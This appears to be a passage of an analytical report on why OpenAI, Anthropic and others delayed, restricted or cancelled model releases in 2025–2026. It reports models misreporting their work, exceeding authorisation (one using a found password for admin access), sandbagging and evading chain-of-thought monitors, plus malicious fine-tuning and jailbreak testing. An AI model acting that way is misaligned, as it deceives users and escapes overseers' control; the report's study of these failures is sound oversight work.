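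OpenAI postponed its open-weight model twice, and the first postponement was not for safety reasons. The model was planned for June, according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’* (2025). On 10 June, Altman wrote that it would come "later this summer" because the research team had done something "unexpected and quite amazing", according to Zeff (2025), in *OpenAI’s open model is delayed*. BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* pointed out that he never explained what that was.

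By 10 July, the press expected OpenAI to launch its open-weight model the following week. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes Altman confirming that plan as he announced the delay on Friday 11 July (12 July in Europe). PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* reproduces his post, in which he wrote that OpenAI needed time "to run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas" and did not know how long that would take.

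OpenAI released two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August. The second postponement, counted from the week of 14 July, lasted 18 to 22 days. If the release was originally planned for the end of June, the total delay was 36 days, and safety accounts for at most 22 of them. If it was planned for earlier in June, safety accounts for a smaller share.

Altman was cautious because "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", The Hans India reported in *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* (2025). OpenAI can correct a model on its own servers, as it did with GPT-4o in April 2025, but it can't correct a copy on someone else's computer. It also can't monitor how people use that copy, and they can train it to stop refusing harmful requests.

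Most safeguards that could satisfy the Preparedness Framework for a model rated "High", such as monitoring and limits on access, do not work once anyone can download the weights. A High rating would therefore probably have ended the plan to publish them.

### Training the model to be dangerous

OpenAI's researchers tested gpt-oss by acting as an attacker, because an ordinary test would have measured only the released version, which an attacker would modify. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) called this method malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Fine-tuning means giving a finished model further training. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

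They first rewarded the larger model for complying with unsafe requests, until it refused almost none. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cyber attacks. For biology, they taught it to use a web browser better and gave it specialist data, including laboratory procedures in which it had to find errors inserted by o3, another OpenAI model. For cyber attacks, they had it practise on capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a player breaks into a system to recover a hidden piece of text. They left out AI self-improvement, the framework's third category, because they thought the model was nowhere near the threshold and that a little more training would not take it there.

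In biology, the fine-tuned model did well on written questions but badly on repairing failed experiments. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that every model scored below the median PhD scientist, who got 42 per cent, on ProtocolQA, a test on errors in published laboratory procedures. On a new test based on unpublished procedures, none reached the 80th percentile of experts, which was 36.4 per cent. In the cyber tests, the fine-tuned model came within three percentage points of o3 on professional-level puzzles, but no model completed any of the five simulated network attacks, even with hints.

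The researchers compared these results with those of o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High, and of the best open-weight models from other companies. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of the four main biology tests and did worse on the other three. The comparison with open-weight models mattered because an attacker gains little from gpt-oss if an equally good free model already exists. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability that was freely available, without substantially advancing the frontier.

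That second comparison probably underestimated what an attacker could do with rival models, because the researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss and gave it a browser but did neither for the others. The result also depended on what other companies had released by then. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, tested the fine-tuned model against DeepSeek's R1, then the strongest open alternative, and found it generally better. The gap was about three to five points when R1 also had a browser, according to Wallace and colleagues. Two more Chinese models then came out, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking, and OpenAI added them to its comparison and found that they had caught up. Part of the argument for releasing gpt-oss therefore grew stronger while OpenAI waited, because other companies had released models that might be just as dangerous.

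### How much of the testing happened during the delay?

The release dates of these rival models show that OpenAI began misuse testing before it postponed gpt-oss and continued it during the delay. SecureBio had finished its analysis of a fine-tuned version of gpt-oss before Kimi K2 came out, and Kimi K2 came out hours before Altman's post announcing that OpenAI needed more tests. Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking on 25 July, so OpenAI was still running comparisons at least two weeks into the delay.

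OpenAI also asked three outside parties to criticise its method: SecureBio, the evaluator METR, and Daniel Kang, a computer scientist. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI reported acting on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers had marked urgent. As a result, it added training data on faulty procedures, created the new test with unpublished procedures, and separated cases where a model refused from cases where it did not know the answer.

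According to METR's own account (2025), OpenAI limited the review to suggestions for drawing out dangerous abilities or adding tests, all of which had to be feasible within 14 business days. The postponement was about that long, since 14 business days from 11 July ended on 31 July, but this may be a coincidence. The reviewers had probably given at least some of their advice before 11 July, because SecureBio had finished testing a fine-tuned gpt-oss by then. METR commented on preliminary experiments with a different model, o4-mini, and wrote that OpenAI then fine-tuned gpt-oss in light of the advice.

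METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication. METR said it removed one reference to a confidential draft at OpenAI's request and did not change its conclusions. The account is fairly critical, which makes it more credible. METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations and judged that OpenAI had fully carried out eight, while OpenAI counted nine.

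The disputed recommendation was to give clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI answered that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share the thresholds or its reasons for them. METR had pressed the point because o3 had already beaten the experts on three of four biology tests, so a rating might depend heavily on the fourth, ProtocolQA. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated the models' performance until OpenAI corrected it.

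OpenAI rejected a reviewer suggestion to remove ProtocolQA from its criteria because the test covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept the test because it measured something the others did not. That is reasonable, but it also made a High rating harder to reach, because the strongest models still failed ProtocolQA. The models also fell short on the test with unpublished procedures, which gives OpenAI some support.

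### Did safety cause the three weeks?

Competition from Moonshot's Kimi K2 is the most obvious other explanation for the gpt-oss delay, but the evidence for it is limited. Moonshot had just released Kimi K2, a free model with a trillion parameters, and OpenAI might have wanted time to improve its own model so that it wouldn't look worse. The Hans India noted the timing, and Goldman reported that OpenAI declined to publish performance comparisons with Chinese open models when it launched gpt-oss. But three weeks is a short time to make a much better model, and no account describes OpenAI retraining gpt-oss. Altman's post about the delay also came only hours after Moonshot's launch, which left little time to study Kimi K2 and rethink a release. Delaying could also have hurt OpenAI by giving competitors time to publish more models, as Alibaba did.

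It is harder to rule out that OpenAI delayed the model because it was unfinished. Aidan Clark, who led the open-model project, called the model's abilities "phenomenal" but said OpenAI wanted one it was "proud of along every axis", which covers much more than biology and hacking. Computing costs, which mattered for the voice mode, can hardly explain the delay, because people who download a model pay for their own computing. Marketing may have played some part in the timing. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on the web, on 17 July, in the week originally meant for the open model. It then released gpt-oss two days before GPT-5.

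Safety remains the best explanation for most of the delay. Altman's statement was specific and made in advance, OpenAI was still running misuse comparisons in late July, and it published its method and results in a form that outsiders could criticise. The case passes the first test because Altman confirmed the planned week. It fails the second because OpenAI has published no adverse finding. Altman asked for time to look, and OpenAI's testers then reported that the model was below the threshold. Without a finding, the case also fails the third test, although the need to test probably did move the date. OpenAI has not described any change to the model's form that resulted from the extra tests. On launch day, it offered $500,000 in prizes to people who found new safety problems in the smaller model, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), but any fix would come too late for copies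 that people had already downloaded.

Altman announced the postponement, but OpenAI has not said who proposed it. The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the fine-tuning tests and concluded that the model did not reach High in biology or cyber offence. OpenAI says these findings informed its decision to release the model, but this does not explain the July decision to wait. The open-weight model could be one of the two that the Safety and Security Committee formally asked to delay, but neither Zico Kolter nor OpenAI has named it.

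## Why did OpenAI hold back Astra and drop GPT-6.1 Astra?

After OpenAI postponed gpt-oss in 2025, its testers reported that the model was below the company's danger thresholds. A year later they found that Astra, a far stronger model, had reached one. OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August 2026, added safeguards, and released it on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra, with its strongest hacking abilities restricted. On 28 September the company dropped the planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than GPT-6 Astra in some safety tests.

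### The August hold

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not "rule out" that Astra was Critical in cyber offence. Tests over the previous few days had shown large advances in coding and hacking, and experts had made similar assessments. The company published its conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

Critical is the highest level in the Preparedness Framework. It covers the same cyber abilities as Tier 3 in OpenAI's governance framework, which are exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems with no human help, or carrying out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. OpenAI's then-flagship GPT-5.6 Sol and a few earlier models had reached only High, according to SiliconANGLE.

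OpenAI had not yet established that Astra met either condition, but it took precautions anyway. It required isolated test environments, limits on network and tool access, and better protection for Astra's weights, and it paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet these requirements. It began monitoring all tasks Astra performed as an agent, including during training. It also expanded its tests of Astra's safeguards and said it would work with government agencies and some AI safety organisations to test the model.

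OpenAI reported on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It was still holding back its largest planned run while it tried smaller ones and gathered evidence that its models behaved as intended. Many Astra jobs also remained on hold until engineers could move them to more secure systems. The company wrote that the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" and that some of the cost was permanent. Monitoring used about a fifth as much computing as the work it covered.

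The two-week pause seems to have been caused more by the Hugging Face break-in than by Astra's rating. OpenAI later said it had paused the training, including some of Astra's, after the break-in to make its training systems more secure. A few days before the 7 August announcement, Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told the Black Hat security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", Axios reported. OpenAI would therefore have lost some time even if Astra had tested as High.

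The largest run restarted on 28 August, once the new security rules were in place. OpenAI said the large runs it had held back were for training future versions of Astra, so the hold probably did not delay the model released on 3 September.

### What a Critical rating required

OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

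In expert-led tests, Astra used a single web file, opened in a hardened browser, to break out of the browser and run commands on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. These results are much stronger evidence than a benchmark score because the targets were real software whose makers had tried to secure it.

The Critical rating required safeguards during Astra's development as well as before its release, but it did not forbid the release. Under the rules that applied to GPT-4o in 2024, even a High rating would have barred a launch. OpenAI announced the rating and its judgement that the safeguards were good enough in the same post, two days before the launch, so the public never saw a period when Astra was rated Critical but not yet approved.

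The safeguards had to protect against attackers using Astra and against Astra doing something harmful that nobody had asked for. To counter attackers, OpenAI trained the model to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round its refusals. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused a wider range of requests from accounts that looked risky. At first, only a small group of testers could use its advanced hacking abilities, and OpenAI planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for people who defend computer systems.

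At a refusal rate of 91.5 per cent, an attacker who tried 20 times would succeed at least once about 83 per cent of the time if each attempt were independent. Real attempts are not independent, however, and OpenAI's test prompts were unusually hard. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its jailbreak tests also targeted the model alone, without the classifiers that stand between it and the public. The access limits mattered because refusal training alone is not enough for a model this capable.

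To check for the other danger, OpenAI ran a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident. It gave each model very hard hacking problems and placed tempting targets in the surrounding systems, so a model could cheat by attacking those systems instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went for the targets in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI also extended its internal monitoring to customers' use of Astra, using software that can stop a task when it detects signs of unauthorised activity.

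OpenAI soon qualified these results, adding a note to the system card on 9 September that a lack of observed failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings. Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute supported this caution. The institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Astra therefore behaved better in OpenAI's test but worse in the institute's, and a buyer would want to know which test is closer to ordinary use.

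OpenAI released Astra despite finding that it could evade its monitors in tests. The monitors partly rely on reading a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers. In *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, the company reported that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling this text and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes got away with sabotage. OpenAI said that these failures came mostly when testers had asked for them, and that Astra broke security rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol overall. This is a reasonable defence of the release, but it relies partly on the alignment tests, and a model that can hide its reasoning is harder to test.

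### No launch date to measure from

OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first warning, but the delay may have been shorter or longer than that. OpenAI had not announced a release date, and Axios described the timing as unclear on 7 August. The company probably had an internal date, since a White House official told Axios that it had "voluntarily informed the administration of their plans to delay the release". On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that it had delayed parts of Astra's "development and release", but outsiders can't tell how late Astra was without knowing the internal date.

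OpenAI's hold on Astra was a delay, and the company had made clear in August that the model would eventually come out, as Axios reported in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*. Astra launched in the same week that Anthropic, Google and Meta announced updates to their leading models, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Selected organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak programme got access first, and paying ChatGPT customers were to follow within days.

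On the scale used for the earlier cases, Astra counts as approved with restrictions and delayed by an unknown amount. It meets the criteria of a planned release and an adverse finding, the second more clearly than any earlier case. The limits on its hacking abilities follow directly from that finding. The staggered launch is weaker evidence, because a company may also admit customers gradually to avoid overloading its servers.

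Government pressure and publicity could also have contributed to the limits. The Trump administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and was drawing up a voluntary review process for new models while Astra was on hold. But the White House official described OpenAI as informing the government, which suggests that the company had already decided to wait. A warning that a model can break into almost anything also advertises the model, and at the launch briefing OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era" (artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine as capable as a person across most work). Publicity alone would not have required OpenAI to pause its own research for weeks, though, or to accept safeguards that it expected to interrupt legitimate customers.

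### The tests that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. The Wall Street Journal first reported on 28 September that the company had dropped the model. It wrote better than its predecessors and could carry out long tasks with less human help, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), a Russian-language summary of the Journal's report.

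In tests, GPT-6.1 Astra deceived users more often than GPT-6 Astra did, sometimes misreporting what it had and had not done. It also went beyond what users had authorised, carrying on with projects without asking permission and trying to use outside tools and services when that could be unsafe.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation", or in how it told the user what work it had done, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Jain also described a trade-off, since earlier models could be "lazy" and give up when a task became difficult, while GPT-6.1 Astra was more persistent.

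Persistence and overreach are closely related. Suppose a user asks an agent to update a company's price list, and the agent finds that the file is locked. A lazy agent reports that it can't finish, while a persistent one might find a colleague's password in an old message and use it. Training that rewards finished tasks will favour the persistent agent unless it also penalises overreach, which is hard to define for every task. If the agent then reports only that the price list is up to date, the user has no reason to check.

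Nobody outside OpenAI knows how bad the results were. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collected comments the next day from researchers who welcomed the decision and wanted more information. Fazl Barez, of the University of Oxford, noted that OpenAI had not publicly explained what it meant by scope and authorisation. He called it "great news" that a company would stop a release over failed safety tests, but argued that independent overseers should take part in such decisions. Denis Newman-Griffis, of the University of Sheffield, called the move one small step and wanted governments to set enforceable limits.

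Andrea Baronchelli, of City St George's, University of London, compared GPT-6.1 Astra to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, which no one would sell. The comparison supports OpenAI's decision but makes it look simpler than it was. Carmakers can build brakes that almost never fail, whereas even GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI was already selling, exceeded its authority in some tests. OpenAI had to decide how much of this behavior was acceptable in a released model, and it has not published any threshold it used. Baronchelli conceded that the information released did not show how likely GPT-6.1 Astra was to cause harm.

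### Cancelled, delayed or replaced?

News reports differed on whether OpenAI had delayed or cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), from the Associated Press, reported a delay. *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, from Israel National News, said CNBC had confirmed that OpenAI had decided against releasing the model. *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026) suggested a cancellation in its headline but predicted delays in its summary.

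According to InfoCity, OpenAI would not release that version but planned to use it as the base for further reinforcement learning and new GPT-6 models. That plan can accurately be described as either cancelling a version or delaying the product line, which explains most of the confusion. GPT-6.1 Astra had not come out when OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) treated the newer model as its replacement.

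Customers got a better Astra 17 to 47 days later than planned, depending on the intended launch date in October. The wait was similar to the one for ChatGPT's voice mode in 2024, but OpenAI eventually shipped voice mode with changes, while it abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra and went back to training. This was the clearest cancellation of a finished model in the public record up to then.

OpenAI did not stop launching other products. Its list of releases and its *Product News and Updates* page give these dates, apart from the cancellation and the launch of 17 November:

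| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 3 September | Began releasing GPT-6 Astra |
| 22 September | Released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models |
| 28 September | Dropped GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 29 September | Released GPT-6.1 Sol |
| 7 October | Began giving GPT-6 to all ChatGPT users |
| 26 October | Released GPT-6.1 Terra, for operating a computer |
| 5 November | Released GPT-6 Cyber, for security work |
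| 17 November | Released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol |

OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol on the day of its annual developer conference, one day after dropping the larger GPT-6.1 Astra. It advertised Sol as close to Astra in ability at a fifth of the price. This made the cancellation easier for OpenAI, because customers who wanted a new model in October could still get one. Sol may also have made GPT-6.1 Astra hard to sell, though no account reports that OpenAI considered this. Jain's published remarks concern only Astra, so they don't show whether GPT-6.1 Sol had the same faults to a smaller degree.

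At the same conference, OpenAI introduced "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra and that it described as built to handle everything. An agent that works continuously has many more chances to exceed its authority than one that answers a single request. OpenAI evidently thought GPT-6 Astra was safe enough for this and GPT-6.1 Astra was not safe enough to release at all, so it must have seen a substantial difference in safety between them.

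GPT-6.2 Astra makes that gap harder to interpret. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work, according to system card passages quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, and it showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. thezvi argued that OpenAI was losing ground, because tests become less reliable as models learn to recognise them.

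Leaving out an obstacle is milder than claiming to have done something that never happened, but in both cases the model fails to tell the user the truth about its work, which was one of Jain's two reasons for dropping GPT-6.1 Astra. So being worse than GPT-6 Astra at honest reporting was not enough to stop a release in November. Either GPT-6.1 Astra was much worse, which is plausible, or OpenAI had become more willing to accept this fault in a more capable product. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing all three models' scores on the same tests.

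The system card does record one smaller effect of the November review. Testers found that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol resisted jailbreaks less well than before, and before launch OpenAI adjusted what the models would refuse. thezvi noted that this only partly fixed the problem.

### Who made the decisions?

OpenAI has not said who decided to hold Astra or drop GPT-6.1 Astra, and its posts about Astra refer only to "we". Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leaders decide, so both decisions probably fell to Sam Altman or someone he had designated. Altman defended the August pause on X, writing that OpenAI had always said it would act if it felt that its models' abilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*.

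Jain explained the GPT-6.1 Astra decision but may not have made it. The Associated Press attributed the underlying concerns to OpenAI's researchers, so the objection seems to have come from staff who tested the model. Jain was also fairly new to the job. Johannes Heidecke, who defended OpenAI's shorter tests as head of safety systems in 2025, had left by 18 August. So had Sandhini Agarwal, a former chair of the Safety Advisory Group. It is harder to credit the decisions to the institutions OpenAI had built, because the people who ran them in 2025 had gone.

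The board's Safety and Security Committee had the power to halt GPT-6.1 Astra even if the model was within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. That power fits the case well because Jain described faults in the model's conduct, while the Preparedness Framework's categories cover dangerous abilities. But reports of the decision quote Jain and do not credit the committee. In May 2025, after rolling back the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to treat deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch. Whoever made the decision, OpenAI kept that promise with GPT-6.1 Astra.

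### Public incidents, Washington and the stock market

OpenAI had several reasons to look careful in September 2026. Days before it dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, it had disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation, and it had paused training of its most advanced models. Rai added that one experimental model had accessed an Australian health database. A new product that ignored the limits of its authority would have repeated the fault then in the news, and any accident with it would have looked inexcusable.

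These incidents add to the test results as an explanation, because they made those results riskier to ignore. They also make it uncertain what OpenAI would have done a year earlier. In April 2025 it released the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts, when few people outside the company were watching for that kind of fault. The 2026 testers may have succeeded because they had measurements, because managers had learned from the earlier mistake, or because managers feared another scandal.

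Training problems are a weaker explanation. InfoCity reported that the September pause, which might have left GPT-6.1 Astra unfinished, did not affect that model. According to Mint, OpenAI told reporters that a different model caused the incident that led to the pause.

The decision also became public at a convenient moment for OpenAI. The next day, 29 September, President Trump was due to meet AI executives in Washington, with Brockman expected to attend for OpenAI, and Altman was to open the developer conference in San Francisco. Altman had joined other industry leaders that month in calling for slower development, and the cancelled model gave OpenAI an example of restraint for both audiences. But OpenAI had never announced GPT-6.1 Astra, so it could have dropped the model quietly, and the Journal, not OpenAI, broke the story. The timing may better explain why Jain was willing to talk about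 the decision than why OpenAI made it.

OpenAI's other launches suggest that it dropped GPT-6.1 Astra mainly because of the tests, rather than to look cautious. A wish to look cautious would also have been a reason to postpone those launches, but OpenAI made more than 20 announcements at the conference, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), and released GPT-6.1 Sol in the same political climate. The only launch it is known to have cancelled that week was the one with a reported test failure. The comparison is imperfect because a flagship attracts more scrutiny than a cheaper model.

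A planned stock listing could have pushed OpenAI either to release Astra sooner or to hold it back, because investors in a newly listed company would want growth but would fear lawsuits and regulation. In August both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing for expected listings, Axios reported. OpenAI's pause was a commercial risk, because Anthropic had said days earlier that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. By November OpenAI had put off its listing until the following year and was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg. It released GPT-6.2 Astra a few days before Anthropic's shares were due to begin trading. Competition may therefore have hurried the replacement, although OpenAI released no new Astra in October, the month it had planned for GPT-6.1 Astra.

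OpenAI also faced pressure from its own employees. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of its researchers would have left without the August pause. He considered the pause a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, also welcomed it and argued that companies should take "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether they choose to or have to. Freedman doubted that OpenAI or Anthropic would always take that long, because the length of any pause would depend on market pressure and on how hard it was to check a model's alignment from inside the company.

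## What did Anthropic, Google and Meta hold back in 2026?

Anthropic restricted a model four months before OpenAI slowed its work on Astra, and for much the same reason. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release to the public. It gave access only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. In June Anthropic released a version with extra safeguards to everyone, and by late November it had paused the general release of some newer models. Google and Meta also held models back in 2026 but explained their decisions far less.

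### How long did Anthropic hold back Mythos?

The fullest account comes from Dario Amodei, who was defending himself in an October reply on X to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. Calvin had criticised Anthropic over a leaked draft of an AI safety bill. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had made AI safer to the company's disadvantage. One was to hold back Mythos. He wrote that Anthropic first had models of this class in February but did not make them generally available until June, when stronger cyber safeguards were in place. He thought this had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

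The second half of that wait is publicly documented, since Anthropic announced the restriction in April and released Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, on 9 June. Amodei is the only source for the first half, and Anthropic would have needed some of that time anyway to test and finish the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. Safety alone therefore probably accounts for closer to two months of the wait than four.

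His claim about the lead is plausible but hard to check. If Anthropic was several months ahead in February, a delay of two to four months would use up much of its advantage with customers, though Anthropic could still benefit from using the model itself. In October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws, so rivals seem to have needed until autumn to come close in that one skill.

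Anthropic's limits on who could use Mythos Preview also failed on the day it announced the model, when a group on the chat service Discord got in, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A limited release keeps a dangerous ability away from attackers only if the company can control who logs in.

Mythos largely meets the three tests for crediting a sign-off. Anthropic had announced no date for a general release, but it had a finished model and obvious customers for it. It named a specific danger when it restricted the model, and it lifted the restriction once it had safeguards against that danger. A shortage of computing power could also have led to a small launch, since a large new model takes a lot of computing power to run. But a company that was only short of servers would have had little reason to choose cyber-defence partners over the customers who paid most.

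Who gave the approval is less clear, because Anthropic rewrote its RSP in February, the month in which it first had these models.

### Warning or advertisement?

Many people in the industry saw the April warning as advertising. Ben Thompson sympathized with them in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, an essay in Stratechery, his newsletter on the technology business. Two months after calling Mythos Preview too dangerous for the public, Anthropic was selling Fable, a version of it with guardrails. Thompson nevertheless found Fable very impressive and could accept that the cautious roll-out was justified.

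He also complained that Anthropic's safety measures repeatedly benefited its business. With Fable, the company began storing all usage data for 30 days, even for business customers whose data it had promised not to store. It said it needed the data to catch jailbreaks and would not train on it, but such data is valuable to anyone who trains models. Anthropic also planned to secretly make Fable worse at helping people build large language models, which it estimated would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. It dropped the secrecy after the launch, and Fable now openly passes those requests to an older model, Opus 4.8.

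The limit on building language models is a poor example of a safety measure, because it protects Anthropic from competitors whether or not it protects anyone else. The hold on Mythos is a better example, because publicity alone does not explain why Anthropic gave up two months of sales. Releasing Fable did not contradict Anthropic's April warning, which concerned a model without the new safeguards. Anthropic continued to restrict the Mythos versions to vetted organisations.

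Commercial motives may better explain why the wait ended when it did. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing on 1 June, eight days before it released Fable 5. The launch date alone can't show whether Anthropic released the model because its safeguards were ready or because it needed a strong product in June.

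### Who switched Fable 5 off?

Shortly after its launch, Fable 5 was unavailable for about 18 days. The US government, citing national security, had ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company said it could comply only by switching both models off for every customer, presumably because it could not reliably tell which customers were American.

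The government's letter did not explain the concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. In a demonstration Anthropic watched, the technique exposed a few minor, already known software flaws. The company said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Stratechery reported that the government seemed to have learned of the jailbreak through Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and runs its models for customers. Senior Anthropic staff went to Washington to argue that the order was a misunderstanding. White House officials suggested that the company's leaders were being careless about a legitimate concern.

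The 18-day suspension therefore doesn't belong on the scale of sign-off outcomes. It wasn't a safety hold by Anthropic, which had approved the release and opposed the order that interrupted it.

If somebody got round Fable's safeguards within days, the safeguards that had justified ending the Mythos hold were weaker than they looked. Anthropic replied that narrow jailbreaks are inevitable and that there was no evidence of a universal one, meaning a technique that defeats the safeguards for any request. The distinction is fair, because no model would pass a sign-off that ruled out every jailbreak. But it leaves Anthropic to decide which jailbreaks are narrow enough to accept.

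In late July the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by models, 17 of them by Mythos 5, in 10 of 122 test runs, according to Freedom Bunker. The comparison between models means little without knowing how many runs each one had. But Anthropic had held Mythos back mainly because of what attackers might do with it, and in these tests the model exceeded its instructions with no attacker involved.

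### From "no need to slow down" to a pause

In mid-August, when OpenAI was pausing work on its models, Anthropic still maintained that its own safeguards made a slowdown unnecessary. By 1 September it had paused some training after Claude models took unauthorised actions during security tests run without their normal cyber safeguards, Axios reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The company stopped developing new product features and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet set security criteria before it could return to its usual work.

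Anthropic gave more detail in its stock market prospectus, published on 26 October. Four models had reached real computer systems outside their test environments, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). When one of them could not solve a task, it found a stored password, used it to gain administrator access to someone else's system, changed settings and read an individual's personal data. Anthropic blamed a testing partner for leaving the internet connection on. It suspended some cyber tests it normally runs before a release.

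A company that pauses its pre-release tests must either wait for them to resume or sign off on a model with less evidence. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, three weeks after the pause became public.

Ten days before that launch, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that work on the risks could keep up. Dianne Penn, who runs product management for Anthropic's research, later told CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing." The distinction makes some sense, because a company can slow development of its next generation of models while it sells the current one, but it also makes the commitment hard to break.

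### Three measures that the press ran together

On 30 November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposed principles for new laws and described steps that Anthropic had already taken on its own. In three of those steps Anthropic held something back, and many reports treated the three as one. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) presented the six weeks as a delay to the public release of a single model, although it also quoted the passage in which Amodei distinguished the steps.

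| What Anthropic held back | Which model | Dates given | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release | "New frontier models", none named | None; until its misuse classifiers improve | The classifiers fell short of what more capable models require |
| Full internal deployment | One frontier model, not named | None | More testing, and stronger monitoring and controls |
| Pretraining | The next model, not named | From November to January, at least six weeks | Protecting the weights from theft, and better alignment |

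Only the pause on general release concerns a sign-off in the ordinary sense. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found its misuse classifiers "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". A classifier that is good enough for one model can be inadequate for the next. Suppose a classifier misses one harmful request in 100, and a new model succeeds at five times as many of the missed requests as the old one did. If attackers try as often as before, the classifier must now miss only one in 500 to keep successful attacks from rising.

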